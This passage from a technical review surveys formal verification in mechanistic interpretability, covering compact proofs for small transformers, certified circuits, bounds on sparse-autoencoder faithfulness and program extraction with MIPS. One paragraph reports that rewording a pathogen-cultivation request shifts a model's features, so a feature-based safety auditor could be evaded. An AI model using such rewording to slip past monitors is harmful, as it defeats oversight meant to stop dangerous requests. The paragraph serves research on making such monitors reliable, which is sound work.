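| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, bounding each term separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with the bypass route also simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |
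| The same, with a cruder bound on the leftover error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The fourth row's bound is lower than the third's because bounding related terms separately treats them as independent, as with intervals. In the third row, Gross and colleagues avoided most of this loss by moving the average of one term into the other before finding the minimum.

### What a short proof is evidence of

Researchers often test an explanation by setting the parts of the network that it leaves out to zero or to typical values, but a proof has to assume that those parts take the most harmful values possible. A high bound is possible only if the unexplained parts can do little damage, so tighter bounds indicate a more faithful explanation. Consistent with this, proofs that relied on the preference for larger numbers gave higher bounds for those of the 151 networks in which that preference dominated the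 attention weights more completely, even when the proofs were equally long.

The length of a proof also matters, because running every sequence gives the best bound but requires no explanation of how the network works. If a system is a table of 65,536 answers for pairs of 8-bit numbers, a program that reads only half the entries cannot prove an accuracy above 50%, since every entry it skipped could be wrong. An engineer can verify the comparator by checking eight stages. A proof can be both short and tight only if the system handles many inputs in the same way, so the length of the shortest tight proof distinguishes the table from the comparator, which no test of their outputs can do.

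Each transformer has only about 8,300 parameters for 16.8 million sequences, too few to store a full table of answers. The proofs add an account of the structure shared across sequences, a single pattern of attention that ranks all 64 numbers by size. This is close to what Davies meant by one mechanism behind a whole pattern of answers. However, the proofs that use the whole explanation guarantee correct answers on only about 70% of sequences. The 95.3% bound depends on little more than the transformer's architecture, so it is weaker evidence for this mechanism.

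Small errors were the main obstacle to better bounds. Gross and colleagues could replace the attention weights with a single pattern with little loss if they first multiplied together the matrices that produce those weights. When they simplified each matrix separately to save computation, they had to assume that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. This gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error and a trivial bound on accuracy. Ten thousand errors of 0.001 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, in which case no short proof can use the cancellation. They suggest that researchers may have to accept arguments about typical errors instead of guarantees.

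### Rival explanations of one kind of network

Bounds can also help researchers choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so 14,400 pairs. Chughtai and colleagues had argued that such networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues had argued that individual neurons detect whether the answer belongs to a particular class, such as the rearrangements that move the first object to third place.

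Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had missed, a small set of vectors that the rearrangements permute among themselves. If a network uses these vectors exactly as they describe, it treats every pair in the same way, so a single run shows whether it is right about all 14,400. No trained network does this exactly, so their verifier builds an ideal version and calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the others. Then, for each pair, it calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Where the lead is larger than this difference, the real network must also be right.

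On 100 trained networks, the explanation based on classes never produced a bound above 0%. The new explanation gave an average bound of 50.4% and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds to try every pair. The bound was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and near 0% for about half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with bounds near 0% actually departed from the explanation, for instance because they lacked some of the neurons it requires.

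A bound of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever turned the explanation into a proof may have made needlessly harsh assumptions. Stander and colleagues' observations were true of every network, and the new explanation implies them. A tight bound, however, is strong evidence for an explanation. An intervention can refute an explanation if the network doesn't behave as the explanation predicts, but passing one may be little evidence in its favour. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have worked as Stander and colleagues proposed, and the results still pointed in the same direction as before.

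In both studies, people had to design the proof for the task by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines an automatic method based on a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers with one list of features, only a few of them active at a time. If layer l can magnify a difference by at most K_l, and the description adds an error of t_l at that layer, the total error satisfies

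e_l ≤ K_l × e_(l−1) + t_l.

With K = 10 and t = 0.01 at every layer, the bound grows over four layers from 0.01 to 0.11, 1.11 and 11.11. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave useful bounds within single layers but none for the whole model. Training the crosscoder so that its features interacted less made the description easier to bound. After this training, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of what the full description achieved, up from 10%.

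### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers often want to know which parts of a network perform a task before they ask how those parts work. A circuit is a subset of components that reproduces the network's behaviour when all the others are held at substitute values, a step called patching. Standard methods test a candidate circuit on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced these tests with proofs of three kinds:

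- **Input robustness:** the circuit's scores stay within a set tolerance of the full network's scores for every input in a region around the given ones.
- **Patching robustness:** on the given inputs, the scores stay within the tolerance whatever values the other components take for any input in a region.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains no unnecessary components, in one of four senses of increasing strength.

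To prove input robustness, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and ask α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two sets of scores. For patching robustness, the two halves receive separate inputs, and the full network supplies the substitute values. The search starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the property still holds. The table compares this method with a search that checks only samples, for input robustness on image networks:

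| Images | Sampled circuits that proved robust | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour images | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than half a second per circuit. The search rejects any circuit that is not robust, so all the certified circuits are robust by design. It is more informative that most sampled circuits failed and that the certified ones were only slightly larger. The patching results were similar. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found with the usual substitutes, zeros or average values, remained faithful under every substitute in the region.

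Minimality has several senses, as a small example shows. Six components feed an "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Their values are x2, x1, x1, x1 xor x2, x1 xor x2, and 0. The repeated values cancel, so the output is always x2. The first component alone is a faithful circuit. The second and fourth together are another, since x1 xor (x1 xor x2) = x2, and neither is enough alone. A search that removes components until removing any other would make the circuit unfaithful may stop at this pair and miss the smaller circuit.

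These certificates prove less than Davies's conditions require. They show which components are sufficient for inputs near certain images, but not what rule those components follow. Each circuit also covers only one batch of images and inputs close to them, so different batches could depend on different circuits.

### Replacement networks for language models

Individual neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits built from them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train replacement networks to imitate parts of the model using features that are rarely active and easier to label. A sparse autoencoder, for example, reconstructs a layer's activity from a few active features. Researchers then interpret the replacement's features, which are informative about the model only if the replacement computes the same thing.

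Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example in which a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features for the biological sense of "culture". When the request is slightly reworded, the most strongly activated features concern workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the features would block the original request but allow the reworded one.

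Ladner and Althoff tested models from five families by comparing the 20 strongest features before and after a change of wording. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. For the sparse autoencoders of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average overlap to 0.37, or about 11 shared features out of 20. Rewriting the whole sentence reduced it to 0.13, or about 5 out of 20. The autoencoders of Gemma 2 2B had higher overlap, at 0.78 and 0.54. These figures cover only the rewordings that were tested, and others could reduce the overlap further.

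They then looked for guarantees. For a set H of internal states, they asked a verifier to prove that

|model component(h) − replacement(h)| ≤ δ for every h in H,

in every coordinate of the output. Repeated queries found the smallest δ the verifier could prove, and attacks found differences that really occur, so the true limit lies between the two. In GPT-2 the gap grew in later layers. The differences found by attacks grew as well, which rules out the possibility that the verifier had merely become less precise.

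Using the verifier's bounds during training reduced the certified gap by about 90% for the autoencoder at GPT-2's sixth layer. It also cut the average number of active features by 81%, to 13.9. Even so, the verifier could prove stability for only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features, meaning that they would stay among the strongest under every permitted change. This may be due to GPT-2 rather than the replacement. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the single-synonym changes, and a faithful description of a fragile model should change too. Stable features don't guarantee faithfulness either, since a replacement that showed the same harmless features for every input would be perfectly stable.

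The certificates cover one layer at a time. Verifiers cannot yet track every possible rewording through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's set H from the states that sampled rewordings produced. A rewording they did not sample could produce a state outside the set. They hope to connect the layers by proving that each layer's outputs fall inside the next layer's set, but the set they used for the sixth layer is about five times too small. Even connecting all the layers would not show that the replacement has a feature for everything unsafe that the model might represent.

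### Extracting a program from a network

A program extracted from a network is easier to verify than the network itself. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that extracts programs from recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry an internal state from each item to the next. MIPS trains the smallest network it can find that makes no errors in testing, simplifies its weights, sorts its internal states into discrete groups, and searches for the simplest formulas that link them.

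For a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry bit. The program MIPS extracted is the method children learn for adding by hand, in base two. MIPS extracted correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not solve. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS failed to extract a program for returning the largest number seen so far, although the trained network had passed every test, so a failed extraction is poor evidence that a network has no mechanism to extract.

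Michaud and colleagues proved in Dafny that the addition program is correct for any binary numbers, not just those in the test set. The proof is about the program. Only testing connects the program to the network, whose state might drift out of its clusters on inputs longer than the ones in the test. For the program's proof to apply to the network as well, someone would have to draw a region around each cluster and prove three things:

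1. The network starts in the region that matches the program's starting state.
2. From every point in a region, each possible input leads to the region that the program's rule specifies.
3. At every point in a region, the network's output rounds to the digit that the program writes.

The network and the program would then agree on inputs of any length, by induction. Checking the second condition would take 16 queries, one for each combination of the four regions and four possible pairs of digits, and verifiers already handle queries of this kind. The proof would also have to use the network's original weights, because MIPS rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number before it extracts a program.

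Such a proof would nearly satisfy Davies's conditions. Every sum that produces a carry would pass through the same region, and the same rule would apply after that. People who only want correct sums don't need the proof, since they can run the verified program and discard the network.

### When several mechanisms fit

The main objection to all these methods is that several mechanisms may fit a network equally well. For example, MIPS produced two programs from one network that adds the last five numbers in a list. One stores five numbers and adds them. The other, which MIPS extracted without first simplifying the weights, mixes its stored values with constants and returns 483 minus one of the stored values. Both give the same sums because they describe the same computation in different coordinates.

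Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the tests of causal abstraction for the same network.

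Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Alignments usually translate a network's state into an algorithm's variables with a linear map, such as a rotation. If any reversible map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every network can be aligned perfectly with every algorithm for its task. The assumptions are roughly that different inputs produce different internal states and that at least one state leads to each possible answer. A map can then perform the computation that the alignment attributes to the network, by recovering the whole input from the state, calculating whatever variable the algorithm needs, and translating each swapped combination into a state that gives the predicted answer.

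This result does not apply to the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) because the network loses information. The inputs (0.3, 0.8) and (0.1, 0.8) both give x2 = 0.8 and r = 0. If someone swaps in the decision that x1 is larger, the comparator's algorithm should return 0.3 for the first input and 0.1 for the second, but no map can recover that difference from x2 and r. Sutter and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable for networks in general. In their experiments, flexible maps achieved perfect interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, for the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. The maps could also align the algorithm for this task with small trained models that could not do it.

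The theorem doesn't apply if the maps must be linear, but some evidence suggests that networks store certain information non-linearly, and linear maps would miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. One of their results suggests a partial answer, since the maps needed for perfect accuracy became simpler during training. If a random network needs a complicated map and a trained one needs only a simple map, that difference is evidence about which network has the mechanism.

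Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, generalise this reply. They recommend explanations that are simple, unify many observations and are hard to vary. They score an explanation by the log probability it gives the data, minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if every small edit lowers the score. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, similarly balance an explanation's faithfulness against its complexity. Both proposals depend on the measure of complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three (the number of entities, the length of the description and the length of the shortest program that generates it) and acknowledge that different measures can rank explanations differently.

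A complicated map from a network to an algorithm makes a compact proof longer, because the proof has to check the map. If the map for an accurate network contains a hidden table of answers, the extra checking means that the proof is no longer short. And no sound proof can show that a random network is highly accurate when it isn't, however cleverly someone aligns it with an algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as promising for similar reasons. But the method has so far worked only for very small networks, and two different explanations could still give equally short and tight proofs.

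Some disagreements between explanations also turn out to be harmless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe Chughtai's and Stander's explanations as inconsistent, but Wu and colleagues showed that the neuron patterns each had observed were compatible and together imply part of the new explanation. Davies's conditions require a single structure behind the pattern of answers, but that structure can be described in more than one way. The two programs for adding five numbers both satisfy that requirement. Disagreement threatens a claim of competence more if one explanation describes a general mechanism and another, equally simple and faithful, describes a patchwork of special cases, because the two lead to different expectations about inputs that no proof has covered.
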